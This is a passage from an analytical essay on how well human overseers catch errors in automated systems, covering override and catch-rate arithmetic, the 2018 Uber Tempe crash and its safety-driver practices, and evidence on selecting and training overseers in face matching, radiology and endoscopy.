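Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. According to an external audit by the Eticas Foundation, officers kept the tool's rating in about 95 percent of cases. An override rate this low does not by itself prove that overseers simply do as the computer tells them.

It may be true, but the figure alone can't prove it. Here are three invented police forces, each of which handles 1,000 ratings and changes 50 of them:

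| | Wrong ratings | Wrong ratings corrected | Correct ratings changed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, careful officers | 40 | 36 | 14 | 90% |
| Accurate tool, careless officers | 40 | 4 | 46 | 10% |
| Inaccurate tool | 200 | 40 | 10 | 20% |

All three have an override rate of 5 percent. In the top row it reflects good oversight, because a tool that is rarely wrong needs few corrections. In the bottom row the officers are usually right when they step in, but they do so far too rarely. A low override rate is alarming only when it is well below the system's error rate, as at the bank that changed 10 loan files when about 300 were wrong.

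A risk rating is also harder to check than a loan file with a misread salary. A woman rated low risk may later be attacked even though the rating was reasonable on the evidence available, and a woman rated high risk may come to no harm because the police protected her. Finding the error rate would require comparing the outcomes of many similar cases while allowing for the protection each victim received, or having specialists reassess a sample without seeing the tool's ratings.

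Where the right answers are known and each decision is a simple yes or no, an employer can work out the catch rate from three figures. Let A be the share of the AI's outputs that are correct, H the share of final decisions that are correct, and O the override rate. Each override either corrects an error or spoils a correct output. Call these shares c and w. Then

O = c + w and H = A + c − w

and adding the two equations gives

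c = (H + O − A) ÷ 2

Dividing c by the AI's error rate gives the catch rate.

Dell'Acqua didn't publish how many of the systems' errors recruiters caught, but his figures allow a rough estimate. With the system that was 85 percent accurate, recruiters overrode about 26 of every hundred recommendations and made 74 correct decisions. This implies that they corrected about 8 of the system's 15 errors and overrode about 18 correct recommendations. With the 75 percent system, they overrode 47 recommendations, including about 24 of the 25 errors and 23 that were correct. The same calculation gives no errors caught for the system that was always right, as it should.

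These estimates could be off by several points because the published averages are rounded and statistically adjusted. Still, a fall from nearly all errors caught to about half is better evidence of complacency than the small difference in overall accuracy. But the better system's errors may also have been harder for people to catch, because a better system makes fewer easy mistakes. Recruiters spent less time with the better system, which suggests that attention played some part, but we can't tell from the experiment how much.

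Overseers can also catch many of a system's errors and still lower overall accuracy. The recruiters with the 85 percent system caught about half its errors, yet the employer would have hired better by using the system alone. The catch rate by itself would not show this, but someone who looks only at overall accuracy might conclude that human oversight is pointless, even in a field where the errors that people catch are the most harmful.

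### When the overseer knows something the machine does not

Child protection is a more encouraging example. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied workers in the United States who answer calls about suspected child abuse and use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some incorrect scores. The researchers could work out what the tool should have shown, so they could compare how the workers treated correct and incorrect scores.

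The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They were doing their jobs with real families, and nobody had told them they were in an experiment about errors. This finding counts against any claim that professionals inevitably defer to software.

The finding is only that workers were less likely to follow wrong scores, so they may still have missed many of them. "Wrong" here means different from what the tool would have shown without the technical fault, and a correctly calculated score can still be a bad guide to whether a child is in danger. The fault may also have produced scores that looked odd beside the rest of the file, and such errors are easier to notice than a consistent bias.

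The call workers could compare the score with what the caller had said, and I suspect that this matters more than their profession.

Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment had a short list of facts about each applicant, and the software had already used similar facts to make its prediction, so they had little extra evidence for disagreeing with it. A call worker who has just heard a frightened neighbour describe a child's injuries has a reason to distrust a low score, even if she knows nothing about how the software works.

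Professionals can fail to correct an AI system's error when it isn't visible in the individual case. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. One version of the system discriminated, and another was designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender but still affected by their own prejudices. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

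Inattention may have little to do with this result. A recruiter who reviews rejected women one at a time may find a plausible reason for each rejection, and only a count over hundreds of applications would show that the system favors men. Reading each file more carefully would not necessarily help. The employer could ask the recruiter or someone else to do the count.

### Experienced users and AI agents

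AI agents turn case review into something more like continuous monitoring. The user of a coding agent can approve each step before it happens, or let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that newer users of its coding agent let it run without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions of experience, the share was more than 40 percent.

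This resembles the pharmacist who stops opening packets from a reliable robot. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for newer users. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message. Experienced users had apparently switched from routinely approving steps to intervening when they saw a need. This could be a sensible use of limited attention, since a person who approves every step may soon be clicking without reading.

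Like overrides, however, interruptions don't show how many of the agent's mistakes the user missed. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would give them more to interrupt, and people who gave up on the agent early are missing from the experienced group. The figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and describe people who mostly supervise work they asked for themselves. An employee assigned to watch agents that serve other departments may care less about the result and know less about what it should look like.

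### How far the findings apply to professional overseers

The findings on complacency apply most securely to professionals who monitor a system continuously while doing other work. The flight simulation identified the conditions that produce complacency, and the 2010 review found it in experts. An operator who supervises several AI agents between meetings works under those conditions, and her qualifications give little reason to expect her to avoid complacency.

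The vigilance decrement is a more limited threat. It is a risk for professionals who watch for faint, rare signals without a break, but a well-designed display can prevent much of it. It matters little for case review unless a quota sets the pace.

There is moderate evidence that professionals rely too much on AI in case review. Recruiters did less to check a better system, but the experiment lasted about an hour, and the systems made many more errors than most employers would tolerate. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect, so overseers of more accurate systems may miss a larger share than the recruiters did. The call workers show that professionals can resist a wrong score in their daily work, at least when they have their own evidence to compare it with. Employers can answer the critics better by giving overseers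 that evidence and the time to use it than by only hiring people with the right certificates.

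## People employed to supervise automated cars

Recruiters and child-protection call workers do a different job from drivers of partly automated cars. Safety drivers, who supervise automated cars under test, do nearly the same job as those drivers, but they are employed to do it. If an employer's powers are enough to keep people attentive, safety drivers should stay more attentive than people driving their own partly automated cars.

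At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's software was driving, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. After a 20-month investigation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its conclusions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes Uber's hiring, training and working practices.

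### How Uber chose and trained the safety driver

The safety driver was 44 and had joined Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing the software, in June 2017. She had previously moderated online content and driven part-time for Uber's ride service. Applicants needed one to three years' driving experience, depending on their age, and had to pass an interview, a criminal background check and a written test of driving knowledge. Uber rejected anyone with more than three minor traffic offences or any major one in the past three years, or a serious offence such as drink-driving in the past seven. The safety driver had two recent speeding offences, which was within the limit.

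Her training took up most of July 2017. It started with company policies, then moved to a closed course in Pittsburgh, where trainees practised emergency manoeuvres and learned how the software worked and where it was weak. Motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians, including people crossing outside a crosswalk. Trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test before practising on public roads with an experienced colleague. Uber told them to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake.

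By the night of the crash, the safety driver had spent 152 hours supervising the software and had driven the 11.2-mile test loop in Tempe 73 times. She and other safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing where there was no crosswalk. She therefore had practice with almost exactly the hazard she failed to see.

Uber also clearly banned the use of hand-held devices while driving, and a poster beside the drivers' lounge repeated the ban. Handling a phone at the wheel was a "critical" offence, and the penalty was dismissal. The NTSB criticised Uber for putting the ban in a general policy booklet instead of having each driver sign it separately. But the driver involved had signed a statement that she had read the booklet's rules and would follow them, so a second signature seems unlikely to have changed much.

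### From two people to one

When she began training, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel, and the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017 Uber gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. A new tablet had made it simpler to record events, and Uber could run more cars if each needed only one person. She started working alone on 25 October.

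The tablet made recording easier, but a person working alone had to look away from the road to use it. The change also removed a second person who could watch the road and, as the NTSB pointed out, remind the driver of her responsibilities. She probably would not have watched a television show on her phone with a colleague in the next seat.

Her usual shift ran from 4:00 p.m. to 2:30 a.m., four days a week, with a half-hour break and two ten-minute breaks. Uber allowed up to ten hours of driving and required a break after four and a half. Employing her gave Uber more control over her attention, but it also gave her a duller task than a car owner has. Uber paid its staff to leave the software on and go round the same streets, whereas owners who get bored with supervising their car can switch the system off and drive.

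### The last six seconds

Cabin video shows her taking a phone out of her backpack about 15 minutes before the drive and putting it at the bottom of the centre console, out of the camera's view. Streaming records show that a television show was playing on her account from 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, until after the crash. She looked down towards the console for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

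She could still respond to alerts. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The harder part of her job was noticing hazards when no alert sounded.

The table combines the car's own data with the video of her gaze.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the console |
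| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian, about 350 feet away, and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Labels her an unknown object and expects her to stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
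| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in its path, recognises an emergency and holds back its brakes for a second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back its brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |
| 0.7 after | | Brakes |

Uber's developers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its label for the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's lane.

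Uber deliberately delayed braking by one second because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay was meant to let the software check the hazard and give the safety driver time to take over, but the software did not warn her during that second. If the hardest braking that Uber permitted could not prevent a crash, the software did not use it to make the crash less severe.

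The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the test software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with its system working. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber relied on its employee alone, without the protection an ordinary owner of the same model would have had.

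An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that she would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond. Street lights lit the road and nothing blocked the view.

### What Uber did with its cabin video

Uber had a way to find out that its safety drivers were using phones, because every test car had a camera facing the driver. Managers said they checked recordings at random, but Uber couldn't show how often, because it kept records only when a check found an offence. It told investigators that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report about a particular driver.

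Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 safety drivers who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy prescribed dismissal. The cases should have worried the company more than they seem to have done, because managers had found them largely by following up reports, and there were probably others whom nobody had reported. Managers also had no count of the recordings they had watched, so they couldn't tell what share of drivers were using phones.

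Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched this driver's recordings before the crash. No colleague had reported her, and she had no disciplinary record. Uber had given her a bonus for professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017, when she began working alone. She had a 10 to 15 minute debrief with a supervisor after every shift, but these debriefs depended on what the driver noticed and chose to mention.

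Regular checks would not have cost much. The Tempe site had 254 safety drivers and 16 supervisors. Suppose that between late October and the crash, a period of about 21 weeks, supervisors had watched ten minutes of video from each of ten randomly chosen shifts per driver. That comes to about 423 hours of viewing, or a little over an hour a week for each supervisor. If a driver used her phone on one shift in four, and ten minutes of video was enough to reveal it, the chance that at least one of the ten checks caught her would have been

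1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

or 94 percent. A driver who knew about the checks would also have had a reason to leave the phone in her bag.

### Probable cause, and what Uber changed

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also named three contributing failures by Uber, which had not properly assessed the risks of its testing, supervised its drivers effectively or put adequate measures in place against automation complacency. Investigators attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people but had no formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no background in safety management. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian, who had drugs in her blood and crossed outside a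 crosswalk, and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing.

Investigators ruled out fatigue and lack of knowledge. The safety driver understood how the system worked and what she was supposed to do. Supporters of training could reply that her course was incomplete, since Uber's later course covered distracted driving and fatigue. But she had chosen to play the show before the car reached a public road, knowing that company rules forbade it. Better knowledge of the software's weaknesses might have made that choice feel riskier to her, but 152 mostly uneventful hours might also have outweighed anything she heard in a classroom.

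The show was already playing on her phone when she started monitoring the car, so a vigilance decrement can't explain the lapse. Complacency fits better, and NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of it. A driver who has learned that the car usually drives safely may decide in advance that she can look elsewhere.

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended the company's permission to test a week later. Uber closed its Tempe site in May 2018 and resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, with new rules for its safety drivers. The table sorts the old and new rules by the powers an employer has over its staff.

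| Power | Before the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Driving record, interview, background check | Adds a medical examination and enforces drug tests |
| Train | At least three weeks, in class, on a closed course and on the road | At least three weeks, with new material on distraction and fatigue |
| Schedule | Up to 10 hours' driving, with a break after 4.5 | Up to 4 hours in the driver's seat, with a break after 2 |
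| Watch | One person per car; managers rarely review video | Two people per car; a camera detects when the driver looks away |
| Test | Exams and dummy pedestrians during training | Adds annual recertification |
| Sanction | Dismissal for phone use, though managers retrained half of those caught | Each driver signs the phone and disciplinary rules separately |

The new camera chimes when the driver has looked away from the road for several seconds. It also sends a report to a supervisor, who watches the video and decides whether to act. The system therefore alerts drivers whom no colleague has reported, while they still have time to look up.

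Uber also changed the car and the route. It left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It limited testing to a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original point of impact and stopped in time. Because Uber made so many changes at once, nobody could tell from its later record how much the second person or the camera had contributed. Even without the other changes, a year of slow driving on a one-mile loop would have been too little to show it.

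### What good practice asks for

In November 2019, after the crash, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of companies that develop automated vehicles, published voluntary guidance on safety drivers. AVSC (2019) recommends that applicants have at least three years' driving experience and undergo checks of their driving and criminal records, a drug test and a driving assessment. Companies should also look for a "safety mindset", which means interest in new technology without naive confidence in it. Ideally, safety drivers expect the system to fail even after it has worked many times in a row. Training should move from the classroom to a closed course and then to public roads, with regular reassessment afterwards.

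Uber's former practice would have met many of AVSC's recommendations. It required seven years without a serious driving offence, where AVSC asks for three, and its training had the same stages. But it fell short on experience, accepting people aged 23 or over who had driven for only a year. A more important difference is that AVSC recommends at least two people in the car during early testing, so that the one at the wheel can concentrate on safety.

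In December 2020, SAE International revised J3018, its own document on test drivers, to include AVSC's guidance, and upgraded it from an information report to a recommended practice. The document, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), covers the testing of cars that are meant to drive themselves, at Levels 3 to 5. It leaves out driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2, so it gives no guidance to the owners of those cars, who have to do much the same watching. It also gives no guidance on collecting data about how well safety drivers perform, so a company can follow it without finding out how many of the software's mistakes its drivers miss.

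Outside auditors can check whether a company follows such guidance. AVSC announced in December 2021 that TÜV SÜD, a certification body, had audited how the automated-vehicle company Argo AI selected, trained and oversaw its test drivers. An audit's value depends on what the auditors ask to see. Uber's written rules on phones would have looked satisfactory, but asking for a log of video reviews would have exposed the problem.

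A harder test for companies comes from Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleague Beth Osyk. In Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, they propose that a developer should make a structured argument, called a safety case, that its human supervision works. Koopman and Osyk require three things of a credible case:

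- The safety driver is alert and able to respond in time.
- The safety driver handles the failure correctly after noticing it.
- The software fails in a pattern that a person can supervise effectively.

Their last requirement sets the proposal apart from a list of qualifications. A safety driver who is good enough for one version of the software may not be good enough for the next, because people pay less attention as failures become rarer. The number of crashes depends on both:

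crashes = dangerous failures × share of failures that the safety driver misses

Here are invented figures for three stages of the same software, per million miles:

| Stage | Dangerous failures | Share missed | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Improved | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Mature | 10 | 50% | 5 |

In the middle row, the software is ten times better, but the test is twice as dangerous. Koopman and Osyk call this region the "valley of degraded supervision". The software still fails often enough to kill someone, but too rarely to keep the driver attentive. To get back to ten crashes, the safety driver would have to miss no more than 1 percent of failures. Supervision needs to become stricter as the software improves, until the software is nearly safe enough by itself. Uber instead weakened supervision when it took the second person out of the car.

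Koopman and Osyk's curves are hypothetical, like the figures above, so they do not show where the valley lies for any real system. But AVSC also warns that the work becomes harder as errors become rarer, because drivers have to stay vigilant for longer. The argument applies to owners too, and Koopman and Osyk say a similar approach could be used to analyse partly automated production cars. A carmaker that improves its Level 2 system with a software update may move its customers into the valley, and it cannot put a second person in their cars.

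### Can we compare crash rates?

Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while the software was driving, between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. In two more, pedestrians vandalised a stationary car. In one of the remaining two, the test car struck a bent bollard. In the other, a safety driver swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

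This record looks respectable, and it is a reason not to judge all of Uber's safety drivers by the one in Tempe. But it isn't comparable with the owners' record. Uber knew about every scrape involving its cars, while Tesla misses many of its customers' minor crashes, so comparing reported crashes per mile would favour the owners. The roads also differed. Uber's cars in Tempe kept to mapped streets, stayed off highways and did not exceed 45 mph, whereas owners can use driver assistance on fast roads that no test team has checked.

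Fatal crashes are easier to count in the same way for both groups, but there are too few among safety drivers for a useful comparison. Uber's fleet had travelled the Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles if every run was complete. One death in that distance is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true average of about 0.03 to 5.6 deaths over the same distance, a range whose top is more than 200 times its bottom. Adding the miles that Uber drove elsewhere would change the average per mile but not that ratio.

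Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by late 2020, most of them with a trained person in the driver's seat, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) mentions a fatigue management programme for these employees. Mileage on this scale makes crash rates more stable, but a low rate could mean either that the software seldom made dangerous mistakes or that the people caught them. Only the second would be evidence that employing people makes them good supervisors.

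To tell the explanations apart, a company would have to know how often its drivers intervened and what would have happened if they hadn't. It could replay each intervention in a simulator without the driver's actions, as Uber replayed the Tempe crash with new software. This would give roughly the share of the car's mistakes that safety drivers catch. Carmakers would find this harder to do for owners, because they would need detailed recordings from millions of private trips.

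Companies that test automated cars in California have to report disengagements, when the car returns control to a person, but these records are a flawed measure of how fast safety drivers react. AVSC avoids the word "disengagement" because people also use it for routine handovers, such as the end of a planned test or a rest stop. A reaction time also exists only if the driver reacted, so the average leaves out hazards that a driver never noticed.

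The Tempe crash shows how misleading reaction time to an alert can be as a measure. When the system sounded a routine alert 19 minutes before the crash, the safety driver took three seconds to take control. The final alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and she moved the wheel 0.18 seconds later. By this measure, she performed far better just before the fatal crash. But she had already looked up when the alert sounded, and the figure leaves out the five seconds before she looked up, when she was looking at the console. A useful measure would start when an attentive driver could first have seen the hazard.

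Although the rates can't be compared, Uber's safety driver, who had three weeks' training, failed in much the same way as customers who had none. Like most of the Autopilot drivers in NHTSA's frontal crashes, she did not brake in time, and braked only 0.7 seconds after impact. NTSB had found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to two earlier crashes involving Level 2 cars, in Florida in 2016 and in California in January 2018. It drew on the same research on complacency to explain the Uber crash in Tempe.

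### What employment added

As the driver's employer, Uber had screened and tested her and had her rehearse the relevant emergency. It also had a rule against phones, a camera pointed at her and the right to dismiss her. These measures helped only when Uber used them. Before the crash, it put most of its effort into selecting and training drivers, which the AI Act makes compulsory for high-risk systems, and neglected to watch them.

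The Tempe case is strong evidence that a trained employee can fail as badly as an untrained customer. It is weaker evidence that supervising the driver would have saved the pedestrian, because nobody observed her work both with and without supervision. Still, it is easy to see how supervision could have helped. She was breaking a rule she knew about, which a colleague in the next seat would have seen at once and a camera had been recording for more than half an hour. Training could have reminded her of the rule, but someone who looked at the video could have discovered that she was ignoring it.

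Supervising a safety driver would help less if she already watches the road but does not know that the software struggles with people outside crosswalks. Training could lead her to brake before the software does. But she can use that knowledge only if she is looking at the road, so an employer that wants its training to help has to check that drivers are watching.

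## Selecting overseers

Uber chose its safety drivers partly by their driving and criminal records, which probably did little to predict who would keep watching an empty road at night. Selection improves oversight only if employers use criteria that predict what share of errors a person will catch. An employer could test candidates, check how the scores relate to the errors people later catch at work, and appoint the highest scorers.

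Personnel psychologists have a simple formula for the benefit, which assumes that catch rates rise steadily with test scores:

gain in average catch rate = r × i × s

Here r is the correlation (0 for a useless test, 1 for a perfect one) between the test score and the catch rate, i is how many standard deviations above average the appointed people scored, and s is the standard deviation of the catch rate. Suppose loan reviewers catch 60 percent of errors on average, s is 15 points and r is 0.4. A bank that appoints the best tenth of its candidates (i ≈ 1.75) raises its average catch rate by about 10 points. If it appoints the best half (i ≈ 0.8), the rate rises by about 5 points.

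Even a good selection test doesn't help a bank that appoints everyone who takes it. Many deployers are probably in this position. A benefits office with six caseworkers will normally ask all six to oversee its new software, because they know the files and nobody else is available.

### Who is good at comparing faces?

Face comparison is a good test of selection because researchers have measured how well people, including professionals, do it. The AI Act also specifically requires double checking for this task.

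Australian passport officers use face recognition software to find people who apply for a second passport under another name. The software finds the photos on file most similar to the applicant's, and an officer decides whether any shows the same person. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave this task to two groups of passport staff and a group of untrained people. Each person judged 180 lists of eight faces, with 18 seconds for each. Half the lists included an older photo of the applicant.

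| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport officers who check lists among other duties | 24 | 48.1% |
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |

The ordinary passport officers checked about 60 such lists a day at work, but they did no better than people who had never seen one. Someone who answered "no match" every time would have scored 50 percent without finding any fraud. Length of service didn't predict accuracy in either staff group, yet individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, had already found large differences between officers that were unrelated to experience or training. An employer would therefore have gained nothing by picking its longest-serving officers, but might have gained a lot by testing them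 and picking the most accurate.

The examiners were much less likely than the others to pick out a wrong face, but just as likely to overlook the right one. For police who use software to search a crowd, avoiding wrong faces is the more important safeguard, because each one is a software error that the overseer ought to reject. For a passport office looking for fraud, overlooking a match is the more serious failure, and the examiners were no better at avoiding it. With only seven examiners, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

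All the groups would probably do worse in real work. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent, whereas half of the lists in their study contained a match. The prevalence effect should therefore be much stronger at work, and experience may not remove it. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals failed to detect fake identity documents that appeared only rarely.

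### Why the examiners were better

The examiners had more training than the other officers, but their results may not favour training over selection. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) tested four courses that police, passport and other government agencies use. It compared the change in accuracy from before to after each course with the change in a control group, and found little benefit.

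Two of the courses took an hour online, and the 60 students who took them did not improve. A half-day course in person did not improve the scores of 204 staff of an Australian government agency either, although 93 percent of them believed they had improved. The 32 trainees on a three-day course for a British police service improved on a standard test that uses clear photos and on another that includes upside-down faces. But on a test made from realistic casework, with poor images such as CCTV stills, they scored 72 percent after the course, against 71 percent for untrained students.

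Many organisations treat a certificate of attendance from an AI literacy course as proof of competence. An employer that selects overseers by these certificates is choosing almost at random, and may end up with overconfident ones.

Selection and learning on the job are both plausible explanations for this skill with faces, and the examiners' scores can't separate the two. The Passport Office had no formal selection process for examiners at the time, though people who were good at the work may have sought it out. The examiners also worked beside other specialists who could correct them, and Towler and colleagues think that mentoring and feedback may matter more than courses.

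The same difficulty affects the evidence on "super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. London's Metropolitan Police has a unit of them, whose members scored about 15 percent better than university students on standard tests. Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, point out that there is no scientific record of how the police recruited, trained or motivated them. The researchers tested 114 students to find out what selection alone achieves, and brought them back a week later for a version of the passport task with four faces per list.

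Students who had scored at least one standard deviation above average in the first week got 77.9 percent of the lists right, compared with 70.5 percent for the whole group. This gain came without any teaching. The selected students were also better at rejecting the software's wrong suggestions. When a list contained no match, they wrongly flagged a face 13.1 percent of the time, against 20.8 percent for everyone. They found 78.1 percent of the true matches, only slightly more than the whole group's 74.5 percent.

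Balsdon and colleagues call the gain modest and attribute this to the tests. Scores on two standard face tests had correlations of 0.41 and 0.46 with scores on the passport task a week later. First-week scores on the passport task, with different faces, had a correlation of 0.60 with the later scores. A deployer would therefore do better to build a test from its own work than to buy a general one. It would need to collect cases with known answers, which is easy for a passport office and hard for an employer whose software predicts who will do well in a job.

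They also found that averaging the ratings of three students improved accuracy even without selection. With randomly chosen students, accuracy rose from 0.873 to 0.941, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With students from the high-scoring group, it reached 0.963. Most of the improvement from 0.873 to 0.963 came from combining judgements, because different people made different mistakes. The AI Act's double check is a cruder method, because it requires two people to agree instead of averaging their ratings.

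### Whether experts resist wrong advice

Most overseers need knowledge of their field more than skill at recognising faces, so an employer might reasonably select for expertise. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether expertise protects people against a machine's bad advice. In their experiment, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

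| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is in effect the share of errors caught. The most experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as the least experienced, a far bigger gain than selection produced among the students who compared faces. But even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong, and an employer would have to staff its oversight entirely with senior people to do that well.

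When the suggestions were right (middle column), the three groups were within three points of each other. An employer that tested candidates only on such cases would conclude that a junior radiologist oversees the software about as well as a senior one, so a selection test also has to include cases where the software is wrong.

These figures overstate the harm of wrong advice. Correct suggestions presumably helped the radiologists, so part of the drop between the columns comes from losing that help. The suggestions were also wrong in 30 percent of the later cases, which few hospitals would accept in a real product, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers.

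In another experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. In 30 readings of these falsely marked scans, inexperienced readers judged 19 unremarkable without AI but only 7 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. This is more reassuring than the mammogram result, but it rests on 30 readings per group.

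Expertise can also fail after a correct judgment. In a simulation of breast imaging, trainee doctors sometimes classified a scan correctly but then chose the wrong treatment plan because the AI recommended it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that this happened in 19.4 percent of the cases they classified correctly when the AI was wrong. A test of scan reading alone would not have caught these errors.

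Experience helped the radiologists but not the passport officers, possibly because radiologists often find out whether they were right, for example when a biopsy comes back, while a passport officer who lets a fraud through may never hear of it. If so, years of service are a useful criterion only in jobs where people find out about their mistakes.

A senior radiologist's resistance to wrong advice comes partly from years of medical training, so an employer that selects her benefits from training that somebody else gave her. This is weak support for AI literacy training, however, because a short course on how AI works has little in common with a decade of reading scans.

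### Whether expertise lasts

Selecting experts works less well if using AI erodes their expertise. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) raised this possibility in a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Each had performed more than 2,000 examinations. Before their clinics introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, according to The Hospitalist, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

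Several researchers doubted that the doctors had lost a skill. The study ran from September 2021 to March 2022, and the psychologist Johan Hulleman told Michigan Public (2025) that three months seemed very short for losing an ability built over 26 years. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani noted that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. Tired or hurried doctors may have missed more growths.

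The detection rate with AI supports the same conclusion. It was 25.3 percent, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, which is also lower than before the AI was introduced. If the doctors had only come to rely on the software, they should have done at least as well as before while using it. Heavier workloads or a different mix of patients could explain why both rates were lower, but the software may also have been a poor substitute for the attention it replaced.

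In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested instead that doctors who can rely on software to spot growths may practise spotting them less and put their effort elsewhere, such as into inspecting the whole bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it dangerous only if the hospital lets unaided skill disappear. Budzyń and his co-authors replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that proper trials should come next.

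A larger Norwegian study has since found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before using AI, 26.7 percent while using it and 27.2 percent after stopping. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 percent, but it was about the same as at the start once the study adjusted for differences between patients.

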